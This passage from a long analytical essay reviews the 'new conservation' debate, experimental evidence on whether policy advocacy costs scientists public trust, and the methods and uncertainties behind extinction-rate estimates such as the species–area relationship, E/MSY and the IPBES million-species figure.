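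Soulé himself replied in *The "New Conservation"*, an October 2013 editorial in *Conservation Biology*. He wrote that a movement with humanitarian or economic goals "does not deserve to be labeled conservation". This was unusual boundary work because he excluded his opponents mainly for their goals rather than their methods. He predicted that their programme would "hasten ecological collapse globally" and leave tame landscapes with no room for lions, wolves or crocodiles. He also thought that donors to conservation organisations expect their money to benefit wild creatures.

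The same year, Soulé and others, including the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson, wrote to Mark Tercek, the president of The Nature Conservancy, calling Kareiva's views "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". A letter to a scientist's employer applies pressure that a hostile editorial does not. The tone got worse when Stuart Pimm likened Kareiva to a prostitute doing the bidding of industry in a journal article.

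In the most careful reply, *What is the future of conservation?*, Doak, Bakker and colleagues (2014) accused the new conservationists of presenting an ethical preference for human welfare as a scientific finding. They described their own wish to protect nature for its own sake as a value, and asked both sides to make clear where their science stopped.

### Disagreements about facts

The 2011 essay claimed that nature can recover rapidly from "even the most powerful human disturbances". Kareiva and Marvier's examples of resilience included Puerto Rico, which lost nearly all its forest but kept almost all its forest birds, many of which found refuge in coffee plantations until the forest grew back. Another was Bikini Atoll, where the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954 and which later had more coral species than before the explosion. But a higher count does not show that all the original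 corals returned, and the Puerto Rican birds survived because the clearing was temporary. Doak and colleagues replied that ecologists had long studied recovery, and that extinction and some other harms are virtually irreversible. Kareiva and Marvier had themselves written that some ecosystems do not recover on any timescale relevant to people, so the two sides were closer on the science than the 2011 essay suggested.

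They also disagreed about whether traditional conservation had failed. The essay pointed to continuing extinctions despite the spread of parks. Doak and colleagues cited several studies that found losses would have been far greater without decades of conservation work. Comparing losses with what would have happened without conservation is the better test, since a park can prevent many extinctions in a region where the total still rises.

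Soulé denied that people treat nature better as they get richer, arguing that their consumption also grows. Kareiva and Marvier had cited evidence that concern for the environment generally rises with wealth, although it was stable or falling in some rich countries. Both could be right, because people can care more about forests while buying more goods produced on land cleared of them.

Evidence on how to win public support was also mixed. Kareiva and Marvier cited Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who would put the environment ahead of economic growth fell from 61 per cent in 1984 to 36 per cent in 2011. Doak and colleagues cited a different survey, in which Americans' willingness to accept a lower standard of living for the environment had not declined between 1993 and 2010. They added that moral arguments for conservation did at least as well as practical ones in polls. However,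 High Country News described surveys for The Nature Conservancy which suggested that appeals to intrinsic value mostly reached Democrats who already supported conservation, while arguments about benefits to people appealed more to the right.

Even if an appeal to human benefit persuades people, it might lead them to protect the wrong places. Kareiva and Marvier noted that mangroves can save lives in tropical storms. But if an organisation can protect only one mangrove forest, the one that shelters the most villages may not be the one with the rarest species. Doak and colleagues found "essentially no rigorous scientific support" for the idea that protecting nature's services to people will also save biodiversity. This is a serious problem for both the new conservation and Norton's convergence hypothesis.

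### Disagreements about value

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a government is considering three plans for a forest with 100 native species:

| Plan | Species that survive | Families that make a living |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 50 |

Everyone can reject C because B saves more species and supports more families. Choosing B over A loses 20 species but supports 40 more families, so B is better only if saving a species is worth less than supporting two families. Kareiva and Marvier hoped that research would find more plans that help both people and nature, and one of those might be better than both A and B. Doak and colleagues thought that solutions that maximise both were rare. When no such plan is left, someone has to decide how much a species is worth compared with supporting a family.

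Kareiva and Marvier wanted science to be "the arbiter of which strategies are most effective". Science can rule out a strategy that is worse for both people and wildlife, but it cannot choose between one that is better for people and one that is better for wildlife. Doak and colleagues asked who would speak for desert tortoises, Delta smelt and other creatures that bring people no direct benefit, or even cost them money, if conservationists put human welfare first. They added that donors who care most about people can already give to Oxfam. A new conservationist could answer that Oxfam does not compensate families who lose their land to a park, and that whoever creates the park should compensate them.

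### A truce in *Nature*

In November 2014, the marine ecologist Jane Lubchenco and Heather Tallis, a lead scientist at The Nature Conservancy, called in *Nature* for an end to the fighting. They complained that a healthy debate had turned into "vitriolic, personal battles", and that a few voices, nearly all of them men's, dominated it (Tallis and Lubchenco 2014). They proposed an ethic in which conservationists accept every reason for protecting nature and choose the one that suits each audience. Another 238 people signed the article, including Marvier, and Kareiva and Soulé added their names soon after publication.

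The proposal works well for persuading people, since a farmer and a birdwatcher can support the same wetland for different reasons. It is less useful when their reasons favour different wetlands, and Tallis and Lubchenco conceded that conservation would not serve all values equally in every case. Soulé told High Country News that he had signed because it would be nice if everyone could get along, but he still thought people would win any contest with nature.

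### What 9,264 conservationists thought

The quarrel had involved mostly senior North Americans, so nobody knew how many other conservationists shared their views. To find out, Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues ran an online survey, reported in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (2019). Respondents rated their agreement with 38 statements on a seven-point scale. After removing duplicate, incomplete and ineligible responses, the researchers had 9,264 respondents from 149 countries.

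The answers varied along three main dimensions. Measured against someone who answered "neutral" throughout, 5.4 per cent of respondents opposed people-centred conservation and 2.3 per cent opposed "science-led ecocentrism", which emphasises science and the protection of species and ecosystems. By the same measure, 28.1 per cent opposed "conservation through capitalism", the use of markets and corporate partnerships.

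The researchers tried 126 statistical models, allowing for up to nine groups, and found no distinct clusters in conservationists' scores. The scores would have formed two clusters if most conservationists had belonged to Kareiva's camp or Soulé's. Most participants supported both helping people and protecting nature for its own sake. An earlier, smaller study by three of the same researchers, *Understanding conservationists' perspectives on the new-conservation debate*, had identified three distinct positions, so the result may depend partly on the method.

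Respondents were more sharply divided on individual questions. According to the University of Cambridge, 49 per cent thought it wrong to displace people for protected areas, and 57 per cent thought strict protected areas were necessary. While 84 per cent agreed that corporations could be a positive force, only 52 per cent thought conservationists should work with capitalism. Respondents from Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most of the world's biodiversity is, leaned more towards people-centred conservation than those from Europe, North America and Oceania.

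Sandbrook and colleagues had no list of the world's conservationists to sample from, so they circulated the survey through mailing lists and social media. Highly educated people from rich and English-speaking countries were over-represented. More seriously, the survey did not make anyone choose between biodiversity and human welfare, so someone could agree strongly with both aims without revealing which they would put first. The results are good evidence that few conservationists reject either aim, but they provide little evidence of how divided the field would be when the two conflict. Some defenders of ecocentrism also rejected the survey's framework, and *The 'future of conservation' debate* proposes a different way of classifying the positions.

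### A new definition in 2026

The Society for Conservation Biology has since paid more attention to human rights without changing its central aim. One of its committees declared in the *SCB GNB DEIJ Committee Statement* (2025) that conservationists cannot pursue healthy ecosystems separately from equality and human rights. The society's board also endorsed a statement by Indigenous delegates to its 2025 congress. But the mission on the society's *About SCB* page is still to advance the science and practice of conserving biological diversity, and does not mention human well-being.

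Its North American region revisited the definition of conservation after a dispute in Washington State. Conservation Works' *A New Definition of Conservation* describes how Fred Koontz, a zoologist on the state's wildlife commission, suggested a definition that included the "intrinsic value of non-human nature". When the wording appeared in a draft policy in 2023, some hunters and fishers saw a threat to their sports, and a few suspected an animal-rights agenda. Koontz resigned and later urged the society to attempt the redefinition he had failed to achieve.

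SCB North America's board approved a new definition of conservation on 22 January 2026, according to the organization's *SCBNA Develops New Definition of Conservation* (2026), and made it public in July. The definition describes conservation as a practice that protects and restores the natural environment, to ensure "equitable benefits" from nature and "safeguard its value for current and future generations of all life". Adrian Treves, one of its authors, said in the Nelson Institute's *Conservation Defined* that they had aimed to be inclusive. Soulé could have read "its value" as nature's value in itself, and Kareiva could have read it as nature's value to people.

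Most sciences can avoid this kind of negotiation. Chemists can disagree about pesticides without reconsidering what chemistry is, but conservation biologists wrote their values into the definition of their field. Kareiva and Marvier therefore could not propose a different aim without reopening that definition, and Soulé could reply that they had left conservation altogether. The North American region found wording that both camps could accept by leaving open how people should value nature, but that wording offers little help to a wildlife commission choosing between more deer for hunters and more wolves. Koontz recalled that he and his fellow commissioners, faced with such ethical questions, "just kind of kept going around and around in circles".

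## Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Supporters of separating science from advocacy predict that people will trust scientists less after hearing them recommend policies. Supporters of open advocacy expect little harm as long as the science is sound. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested these predictions by asking people what they want from scientists and measuring how they react to scientists who take sides.

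### Advocacy in conservation journals

In *Policy Advocacy in Science* (2007), Scott, Rachlow and colleagues measured how often advocacy appears in research papers. They drew 45 papers published from 2000 to 2004 from each of six leading journals in conservation, ecology, forestry, rangeland, wildlife and fisheries. Three reviewers checked each paper for value-laden words such as "detrimental" and for stated policy preferences. Telling managers to keep exotic species out of reserves counted as a preference unless the advice was conditional on a goal.

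The reviewers found value-laden language in 94 per cent of the 270 papers and policy preferences in 55 per cent. *Conservation Biology* had the most of both, with value-laden language in 58 per cent of its paragraphs and policy preferences in 25 per cent. Lackey co-wrote the paper, and the team applied his strict standard, counting phrases such as "suffered from lower nesting success" that many biologists would consider plain description. Some reviewers found far more advocacy than others. The ranking of the journals is more reliable than the 94 per cent, because five of the eight reviewers separately found significantly more value-laden language in *Conservation Biology* than in any of the other journals.

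Scott and colleagues handed out 1,000 questionnaires at the Society for Conservation Biology's 2006 annual meeting and got 305 back. About 70 per cent of respondents thought the society's journal, *Conservation Biology*, should publish research papers that advocate policies, and a frequent comment was that authors should keep the policy clearly separate from the science. But members of a mission-driven society are less likely than other scientists to object to advocacy.

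### What people want from scientists

A team at Oregon State University put the question to a wider range of people in the Pacific Northwest, where scientists had been prominent in disputes over forests and rivers. *Advocacy and Credibility of Ecological Scientists in Resource Decisionmaking* (Lach, List and colleagues, 2003) examined whether people there thought scientists should act as policy advocates. *The role of scientists in the environmental policy process* (Steel, List and colleagues, 2004) gives detailed figures from postal surveys of 639 people in late 1999 and early 2000. The "attentive public" in these surveys were citizens who had taken part in natural resource decisions, for example by speaking at a hearing. The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed with each statement.

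| Scientists should … | Ecologists | Government managers | Interest groups | Attentive public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only report results and leave decisions to others | 39 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| work closely with managers to apply results | 77 | 90 | 84 | 83 |
| actively advocate the policies they prefer | 16 | 8 | 46 | 36 |
| make the decisions themselves | 4 | 7 | 26 | 21 |

The managers, who would have to act on the advice, liked advocacy least, but they still wanted scientists to do more than hand over their results. Among the attentive public, people with more faith in science as a source of objective truth tended to support advocacy more, with a correlation of 0.38. Advocacy could therefore lose some of its support if it led these people to doubt that science is objective.

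Scientists' own answers depend heavily on the wording. When the Pew Research Center asked members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science whether scientists should take "an active role" in policy debates, more than 80 per cent in every discipline said yes. Only 16 per cent of Steel's ecologists agreed that scientists should advocate the specific policies they prefer. UF/IFAS's *New Research Explores Scientists’ Role in Public Policy Conversations* (2026) describes a similar gap at American land-grant universities. In that study, 94 per cent of scientists thought the political climate called for more public engagement, but some wanted to remain strictly neutral while others favoured open advocacy.

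Americans are divided by party over whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, 67 per cent of Democrats but only 35 per cent of Republicans wanted them to. Worldwide, outright opposition is fairly uncommon. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies.

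### Experiments with policy recommendations

People may dislike advocacy in principle and still trust a scientist who practises it. To measure how advocacy affects trust, researchers randomly assign readers different versions of a text about a scientist. If one group trusts the scientist less, the likely cause is the difference between the texts.

John Kotcher of George Mason University led the best-known experiment of this kind. A member of his team explained in The Conversation that in the summer of 2014 they showed American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The sample was 1,235 people, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. The post had six versions representing different levels of advocacy, from plain information to support for a particular policy. Readers found Wilson about equally credible in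 five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

Wilson's two policies were equally specific, so readers seem to have reacted to which policy he recommended rather than to his recommending one at all. This is good evidence against the idea that any recommendation damages a scientist's credibility. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings, but warned in a commentary that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences.

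In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested how a scientist's credibility depends on what they propose. According to Thürmer and colleagues' summary, a climate scientist who suggested education campaigns in opinion pieces gained credibility compared with one who only gave information. The gain disappeared when the scientist recommended regulations and mandates. Conservation biologists often have to recommend such measures, because closing a road or stopping a timber sale requires an order.

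### Protest and party politics

In July 2024, Thürmer and colleagues tested a stronger form of advocacy by showing 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other explained research to the media "as a neutral expert". Readers rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale) but no less moral or friendly, and they agreed with both scientists about equally. The activist also claimed to see no strong divide between research and activism. Some readers may have objected to that claim rather than to the rallies, so a scientist who kept the two roles apart might have been rated more competent.

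In September 2025 the team repeated the comparison with 636 people and a more disruptive activist, whom police had arrested for trying to block trains. The loss of trust was much larger and extended to other scientists in the same field. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71, against 8.15 for those of a scientist who only did research and taught. However, the second scientist's profile also included organising lectures and giving "evidence-based information" to anyone who asked, while the activist's contained nothing similar, so some of the gap may be due to this favourable description.

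An earlier experiment by R. S. Friedman had found no harm to the credibility of a scientist arrested in this way. Thürmer's team reused Friedman's description of the activist and got a similar credibility rating. However, Friedman had compared the arrested scientist only with others who were politically active in some way. Thürmer's team added a scientist who was not, and participants rated the arrested scientist as less credible than that one.

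Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president affected trust in the journal and in scientists. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. Learning of the endorsement made Trump supporters trust *Nature* much less and American scientists in general somewhat less. When Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's expertise rose by only 0.11 standard deviations.

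A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.85 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to the bottom fifth, while a drop of 0.15 would move them only slightly.

| Study | What people read about | What they trusted less | Loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thürmer and colleagues | A scientist who attends rallies | The scientist's competence | 0.15 |
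| Thürmer and colleagues | A scientist whom police arrested at a protest | The scientist's expertise | 0.63 |
| Thürmer and colleagues | The same scientist | Others in the scientist's field | 0.25 |
| Zhang (Trump supporters) | *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden | *Nature*'s expertise | 0.85 |
| Zhang (Trump supporters) | The same endorsement | The expertise of American scientists | 0.13 |

### From one text to forty years of campaigning

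Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes on one or two short texts, whereas conservation biologists have been campaigning as a field for 40 years. No experiment can test whether people would trust them more if they had stayed silent. Repeated advocacy might reduce trust, or people might get used to it.

One of Zhang's results suggests that experiments may underestimate how much trust scientists lose through advocacy. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure that *Nature* had made one. The second group may have lost trust in the journal long before the experiment began. Similarly, Americans who distrust climate scientists may have assumed that Dr Wilson wanted action before they read his post. If so, his recommendation could not have reduced their trust much further.

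Averages can also hide a loss of trust among one group. About 60 per cent of the people in Zhang's analysis supported Biden. Their trust in the expertise of American scientists rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05 standard deviations, while Trump supporters' trust fell by 0.13. Across the whole sample, trust fell by only about 0.02. A researcher who looked only at the average would probably conclude that the endorsement had done scientists no harm, even though it had widened the gap in trust between the two groups.

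Cologna and colleagues' survey has the same limitation. Its questions were about scientists of every kind, including historians and physicists, so it cannot show how people regard a field that campaigns. It is still strong evidence against a general collapse of trust. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country's average was low. Fifty-seven per cent of people thought most scientists were honest, and only 11 per cent thought them dishonest. But Cologna and colleagues warned that a small distrustful minority can affect policy, especially if it includes people in power.

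The experiments all took place in the United States, where politics and trust in science are unusually closely linked. Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between political orientation and trust in scientists in most of the countries they surveyed, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Scientists who advocate might lose less credibility in those countries.

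None of the experiments tested reactions to a conservation biologist. *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science* (Horton, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) studied the field's own literature instead of its audience. That literature pays little attention to goodwill, which may be a serious omission. When Thürmer and colleagues divided trust in the arrested scientist into expertise, integrity and benevolence, benevolence fell most, by 0.67 standard deviations. People saw the scientist as less considerate and responsible, and a longer list of publications would do little to change that.

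### Colleagues, officials and judges

Scientists need the trust of their colleagues as well as the public. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear that colleagues will doubt one's ability to produce objective knowledge. Colleagues can check the methods and data, so they have less need to judge a scientist by politics. But few of the ecologists in Steel's survey wanted scientists to advocate, and junior researchers depend on such people for jobs and grants. The approval of advocacy among SCB members in 2006 would be little help to someone applying to a department that is sceptical of it.

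Only 8 per cent of government managers in the Pacific Northwest wanted scientists to advocate their preferred policies, but 90 per cent wanted to work closely with them. A biologist trying to change how an agency manages a forest may therefore achieve more by joining its planning team than by writing to a newspaper.

None of the experiments sampled legislators or judges. Legislators depend on particular voters, so a loss of trust among one party's supporters can matter to them even if average trust nationwide stays the same. Judges can read a scientist's analysis and hear opposing lawyers attack it, so their treatment of the biologists in the spotted owl cases tests credibility differently than a stranger's first impression of a Facebook post does.

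### How the predictions fared

For ordinary policy recommendations, the evidence favours supporters of open advocacy. A biologist who says that the state should close a road at night to protect panthers is more like Dr Wilson than the scientist who blocked trains, and will probably lose little public trust. But disruptive protest and party politics do reduce credibility, as supporters of separating science from advocacy predicted. Nelson and Vucetich blamed lost credibility on unwarranted scientific claims, yet the arrested scientist had made none and people still had less confidence in the scientist's research.

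Much American conservation advocacy falls between these cases. When SCB's North American region gives people scripts for phoning their representatives about the Endangered Species Act, it recommends a policy, but on an issue that divides the parties. The experiments do not show whether Republicans would react as Kotcher's readers did to a scientist's call for limits on carbon dioxide, or as Trump supporters did to *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden.

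Even a small loss of trust needs a benefit to justify it, but the experiments found little sign that taking sides persuades people. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans texts about a protest against oil and gas drilling. Support for drilling did not fall when an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest. Zhang found little evidence that *Nature*'s endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. In Thürmer's second experiment, people were less inclined to save energy or buy sustainable products after reading about the arrested scientist than after reading about the one who taught.

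But advocates do not always need to persuade the public. Thürmer and colleagues point out that a protest can work by attracting media attention or pressuring officials, even if it annoys many people who hear about it. Some conservation campaigns depend on even fewer people. To save the Devil's Hole pupfish, Edwin Pister needed a ruling from the Supreme Court, whatever the public thought of him.

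## How extinction rates are estimated and why the figures differ

Whether conservation biologists deserve the public's trust also depends on the accuracy of their warnings. The best-known warnings are based on estimates that the present extinction rate is between eight and 1,000 times the natural rate, or that a million species are under threat. The main international record of threatened and extinct species is the Red List, kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) reports that in 2020 the list included only 882 species that had died out since 1500. Biologists reach the larger figures mainly by calculating how many species a shrinking habitat can support, or by converting recorded extinctions into a rate and comparing it with the rate before human influence.

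### From lost habitat to lost species

Large areas hold more species than small ones, but doubling the area does not double the number of species. Ecologists usually describe the pattern with the species–area relationship,

S = cA^z,

where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and c and z are constants that ecologists fit to data. A higher z means that the number of species rises more steeply with area.

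To predict extinctions, ecologists run the relationship backwards. If loggers clear an area a from a forest of area A, the number of species the forest can support falls from cA^z to c(A − a)^z. The share of species lost is therefore

1 − c(A − a)^z / cA^z = 1 − ((A − a)/A)^z.

The constant c cancels out, so the share of species that survives depends only on z and the share of forest that remains. If loggers clear 90 per cent of the forest and z is 0.25, then 0.1^0.25, or 56 per cent, of species survive and the other 44 per cent eventually disappear.

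With the same z of 0.25, clearing the first tenth of a forest eliminates less than 3 per cent of its species, while clearing the last tenth eliminates the remaining 56 per cent. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* explains that early clearing causes few extinctions because many of the species in a small area also live elsewhere. Its example is the 5,000 or so bird species of tropical rainforests. Halving the forest would eliminate 16 per cent of them, or about 800. But field studies of birds, ants and plants have found values of z from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the predicted loss from clearing 90 per cent of a habitat ranges from 37 to 84 per cent.

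The formula also doesn't predict when species will die out. Species that lived only in the cleared part of the forest disappear with it. Others survive in what is left, but in populations too small to last, and may take decades or longer to die out. Ecologists call these delayed losses *extinction debt*. Suppose the forest had 100 species, ten of which lived only in the part that loggers cleared. Those ten die out at once, and if the formula is right, another 34 will die out later. The evolutionary biologist Sarah Otto calls species in this position the "living dead" in Popular Science's *Are we in a sixth mass extinction?* Some of them can still be saved. If the forest grew back to half its original area in time, the predicted total loss would fall from 44 species to 16.

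Extinction debt makes the method hard to test. If the formula predicts 44 extinctions and only ten have occurred, the other 34 species may be doomed, or the formula may be wrong. Observation can show which is true only if the prediction includes a date by which the extinctions should occur.

### He and Hubbell's objection

In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell gave another reason why predictions exceeded recorded extinctions. They argued in *Nature* that the species–area method overestimates losses because more area must be destroyed to eliminate a species than must be searched to find it.

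Ecologists draw species–area curves from first encounters with each species, but extinction depends on removing the last individual. If a strip of forest is divided into ten equal plots and a beetle lives only in the third and eighth, a surveyor starting at one end finds it after covering 30 per cent of the strip. A logger starting at the same end does not wipe it out until 80 per cent of the strip is gone. The ecologists He and Hubbell proposed counting the species *endemic* to the cleared area, meaning those that live nowhere else.

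One reply is that this counts only part of the loss. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* treats the number of endemics as the immediate loss, to which extinction debt must be added later. If the logger stops after the seventh plot, the beetle survives, but in only one of its two plots.

Another reply is that the share of species lost depends on the pattern of clearing. *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) treats the two methods as complementary and compares patterns of habitat loss for three groups of organisms on four continents. The share of species lost was highest when habitat disappeared inward from the edges of a region, lower when the loss spread outward from the centre, and lowest when habitat disappeared at random. When the loss moved inward, the share of species lost was almost as large as the share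 of area lost. At that scale, the usual formula with a z of 0.25 would predict far too few extinctions, so it does not always overestimate. Random clearing appears less harmful because the scattered remnants include a little of every region, but extinction debt is also likely to be greatest in small remnants.

The formula also assumes that no species can live outside the original habitat, but many of Puerto Rico's forest birds lived in coffee plantations. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* addresses the mismatch between predicted and recorded extinctions with a version of the relationship designed for landscapes people have altered.

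These differences are in method, so two ecologists could use the same maps of forests and species and still predict different numbers of extinctions. Cowie and colleagues point out that critics have called species–area estimates both too high and too low, but that all the estimates indicate significant extinction from habitat loss.

### Counting extinctions per million species-years

The other approach starts with species that have already died out. A simple count is hard to interpret, because there are far more insects than birds and biologists have known some groups for much longer than others. In 1995 Pimm, Russell and colleagues introduced a unit that allows for both, extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). One species that biologists have known for one year contributes one species-year, and

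E/MSY = 1,000,000 × extinctions / species-years.

At 100 E/MSY, the world's 10,000 or so bird species would lose one species a year.

*The biodiversity of species and their rates of extinction, distribution, and protection* (2014), by Stuart Pimm and eight co-authors, calculates an extinction rate for birds. Taxonomists described 1,230 bird species after 1900, and 13 of these are now extinct or possibly extinct. The species had been known for about 80 years on average, or 98,334 species-years in total. Dividing 13 by 98,334 and multiplying by a million gives 132 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

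Rates calculated this way depend on when taxonomists described the species:

| Group | Described before 1900 (E/MSY) | Described after 1900 (E/MSY) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 49 | 132 |
| Amphibians | 66 | 107 |
| Mammals | 72 | 243 |
| Plants | 171 | 60 |

Pimm's team, the source of the animal figures, explained that taxonomists tend to find common, widespread species first, so later discoveries are rarer and more vulnerable. They expected the many undescribed species to be more vulnerable too, which would make current estimates too low. The plant figures, which Cowie and colleagues took from another study, show the opposite pattern, so this explanation may not hold for every group.

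Pimm's team estimated a current average of about 100 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). That is 200 extinctions a year if there are two million species, and 800 if there are eight million. Both figures are far below the 40,000 a year that Norman Myers suggested in 1979.

The team also described a calculation based on how species move between Red List categories. On average, 52 of 22,000 mammal, bird and amphibian species moved one category closer to extinction each year. If species passed through every category equally quickly, they would be dying out at 450 E/MSY. But critically endangered species are less likely than others to move to the next category, perhaps because conservationists give them the most attention.

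### How "100 times" became "1,000 times"

Calculating how many times faster than normal species are dying out also requires a *background rate*, the extinction rate before people had much effect. If the average species lasts a million years, about one in a million dies out each year, which is one extinction per million species-years (1 E/MSY). According to the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society*, 13 fossil studies found that species persist for one to a few million years. If they last one million years, the world would lose one bird species a century.

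In 1995 Pimm and colleagues concluded that recent extinction rates were 100 to 1,000 times those before humans, and would rise another tenfold if every threatened species died out within a century. In 2014 Pimm's team lowered the background rate to 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) and estimated the current rate at about 1,000 times that. The University of Georgia's *Species going extinct 1,000 times faster than in pre-human times, study finds* explains that the increase had appeared to be only 100-fold under the old background rate. A reader could easily have taken the new figure to mean that extinction had sped up, when the difference came from the lower background rate.

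The lower background rate rests on several kinds of evidence. Fossil mammals lost about 0.165 genera per million genus-years, and whales and dolphins of the past few million years lost 0.06. (A genus is a group of closely related species.) For various marine invertebrates, the rate was between 0.001 and 0.01. Pimm's team also used family trees built from DNA. In the simplest model, the number of species in a group grows as

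S(t) = S(0) e^((λ − μ)t),

where λ is the rate at which new species form and μ is the rate at which species die out. Typical values of λ − μ were 0.15 per million years for birds and 0.07 for mammals. Because the team saw no sign that diversity had been falling widely before humans, they argued that μ was generally smaller than these figures.

This argument is weaker than the fossil evidence. A value of 0.15 for λ − μ could mean that λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.05, or that λ = 1.15 and μ = 1. The shape of a family tree can in principle distinguish the two cases, but 80 per cent of the trees in one large collection implied that no species had ever died out, which cannot be right. The team called 0.1 an "order-of-magnitude estimate". *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues 2015), by several of the same researchers, again argued for a rate substantially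 below 1 E/MSY and described recent extinction rates as comparatively easy to estimate.

In 2015, Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues instead used a high background rate of 2 E/MSY, based on mammals, to avoid exaggerating. They still found that every group of vertebrates was dying out between eight and 100 times faster than normal, according to Popular Science. A current rate of 100 E/MSY is 50 times their background rate, 100 times the one Pimm used in 1995 and 1,000 times the one he used in 2014. Much of the difference between the famous multiples therefore comes from the choice of background rate rather than from different estimates of how many species are disappearing today.

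Differences in timescale also distort comparisons with fossils. Geologists can usually date ancient extinctions only to within hundreds of thousands of years or more. If a group lost many species in 1,000 years and then none for the rest of a million, its average rate over the million years would be a thousandth of its rate during the crisis. Palaeontologists mostly see such averages, while biologists who measure modern extinctions over a few centuries can see the bursts. This makes the present look unusual even if similar bursts were common. The effect could partly explain a multiple of eight but is less likely to explain a multiple of 1,000, although that figure depends on the least certain background rate.

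### One million threatened species

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews the evidence for governments, produced another famous number in 2019. It reported that around a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction, a figure that the Royal Society's *What is the scale of biodiversity loss?* repeats. IPBES obtained it by multiplication:

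| Group | Estimated species | Share threatened | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 6 million | 10% | 600,000 |
| Other animals and plants | 2 million | 25% | 500,000 |
| Total | 8 million | | 1.1 million |

The 25 per cent is an average for the groups of animals and plants that IUCN has assessed well. The 10 per cent for insects is much less certain, and IPBES called it tentative. If the true share for insects were 5 per cent, the total would be 800,000, and if it were 20 per cent, the total would be 1.7 million. The number of species is also uncertain. Pimm and his co-authors collected estimates for animals alone that ranged from about five million (give or take three million) to 11 million. Taxonomists have described only about two million species of animals and plants, so most of the million species in IPBES's estimate probably have no name.

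The IPBES figure is a count of species at risk and is not a prediction of how many will die out by a given date. "Threatened" on the Red List covers three levels of danger, from "vulnerable" to "critically endangered". The figure is consistent with IUCN's record of fewer than 1,000 extinctions, because a species can be threatened for a long time and may recover.

### The species nobody has checked

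Few extinctions are recorded partly because most known animal species have never been assessed. By 2020 IUCN had assessed every known bird species and 91 per cent of known mammals, but only 1.6 per cent of known invertebrates, which make up at least 95 per cent of known animal species. IUCN also lists a species as extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", because a mistaken listing could end the protection of a species that still exists. Nobody had reliably sighted an Eskimo curlew since 1963, yet it was still listed as critically endangered when Cowie and colleagues wrote.

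Other species disappear before anyone describes them. The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* uses the term *dark extinctions* for losses missing from the Red List and describes the known ones as a small part of the total.

Critics of extinction warnings, among them Bjørn Lomborg, have used the Red List as evidence that current rates are not unusual. Cowie and colleagues object that some of these critics divide the number of recorded extinctions by the number of known species, which assumes that no unassessed species has gone extinct. In 2020 the Red List recorded 27 species of butterflies and moths as extinct. Of the 158,570 known species in the group, IUCN had assessed only 1,042 with enough data to judge their status. If the same proportion of the rest has died out, the total is about 4,100.

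That calculation can also overestimate extinctions, because assessors may give priority to species already in trouble. IUCN had assessed only 24 of about 4,000 species in one family of water beetles and listed six as extinct, one of which has since been found alive. A sample this small and possibly biased doesn't show that a quarter of the family is extinct.

To avoid this bias, Cowie and colleagues used an earlier study in which experts judged the fate of 200 randomly chosen land snail species. Snails suit this work because their shells last long after they die. The results implied that 10 to 17 per cent of land snail species had died out since about 1500. Cowie and colleagues then assumed that three-quarters of all species live on land or in fresh water, that these have died out in the same proportion as the snails, and that losses at sea are negligible. From this they estimated that 7.5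 to 13 per cent of all known species, or 150,000 to 260,000, had been lost.

Their paper shows how much the choice of figures matters, even for rates based on molluscs alone:

| Basis of the estimate | E/MSY |
|---|---|
| Species that Cowie and colleagues considered extinct (638), divided by all known molluscs (about 80,000) | 16 |
| Extinct species on the Red List (299), divided by assessed molluscs with enough data (6,559) | 91 |
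| Random sample of land snails, extended to all known species | 150–260 |

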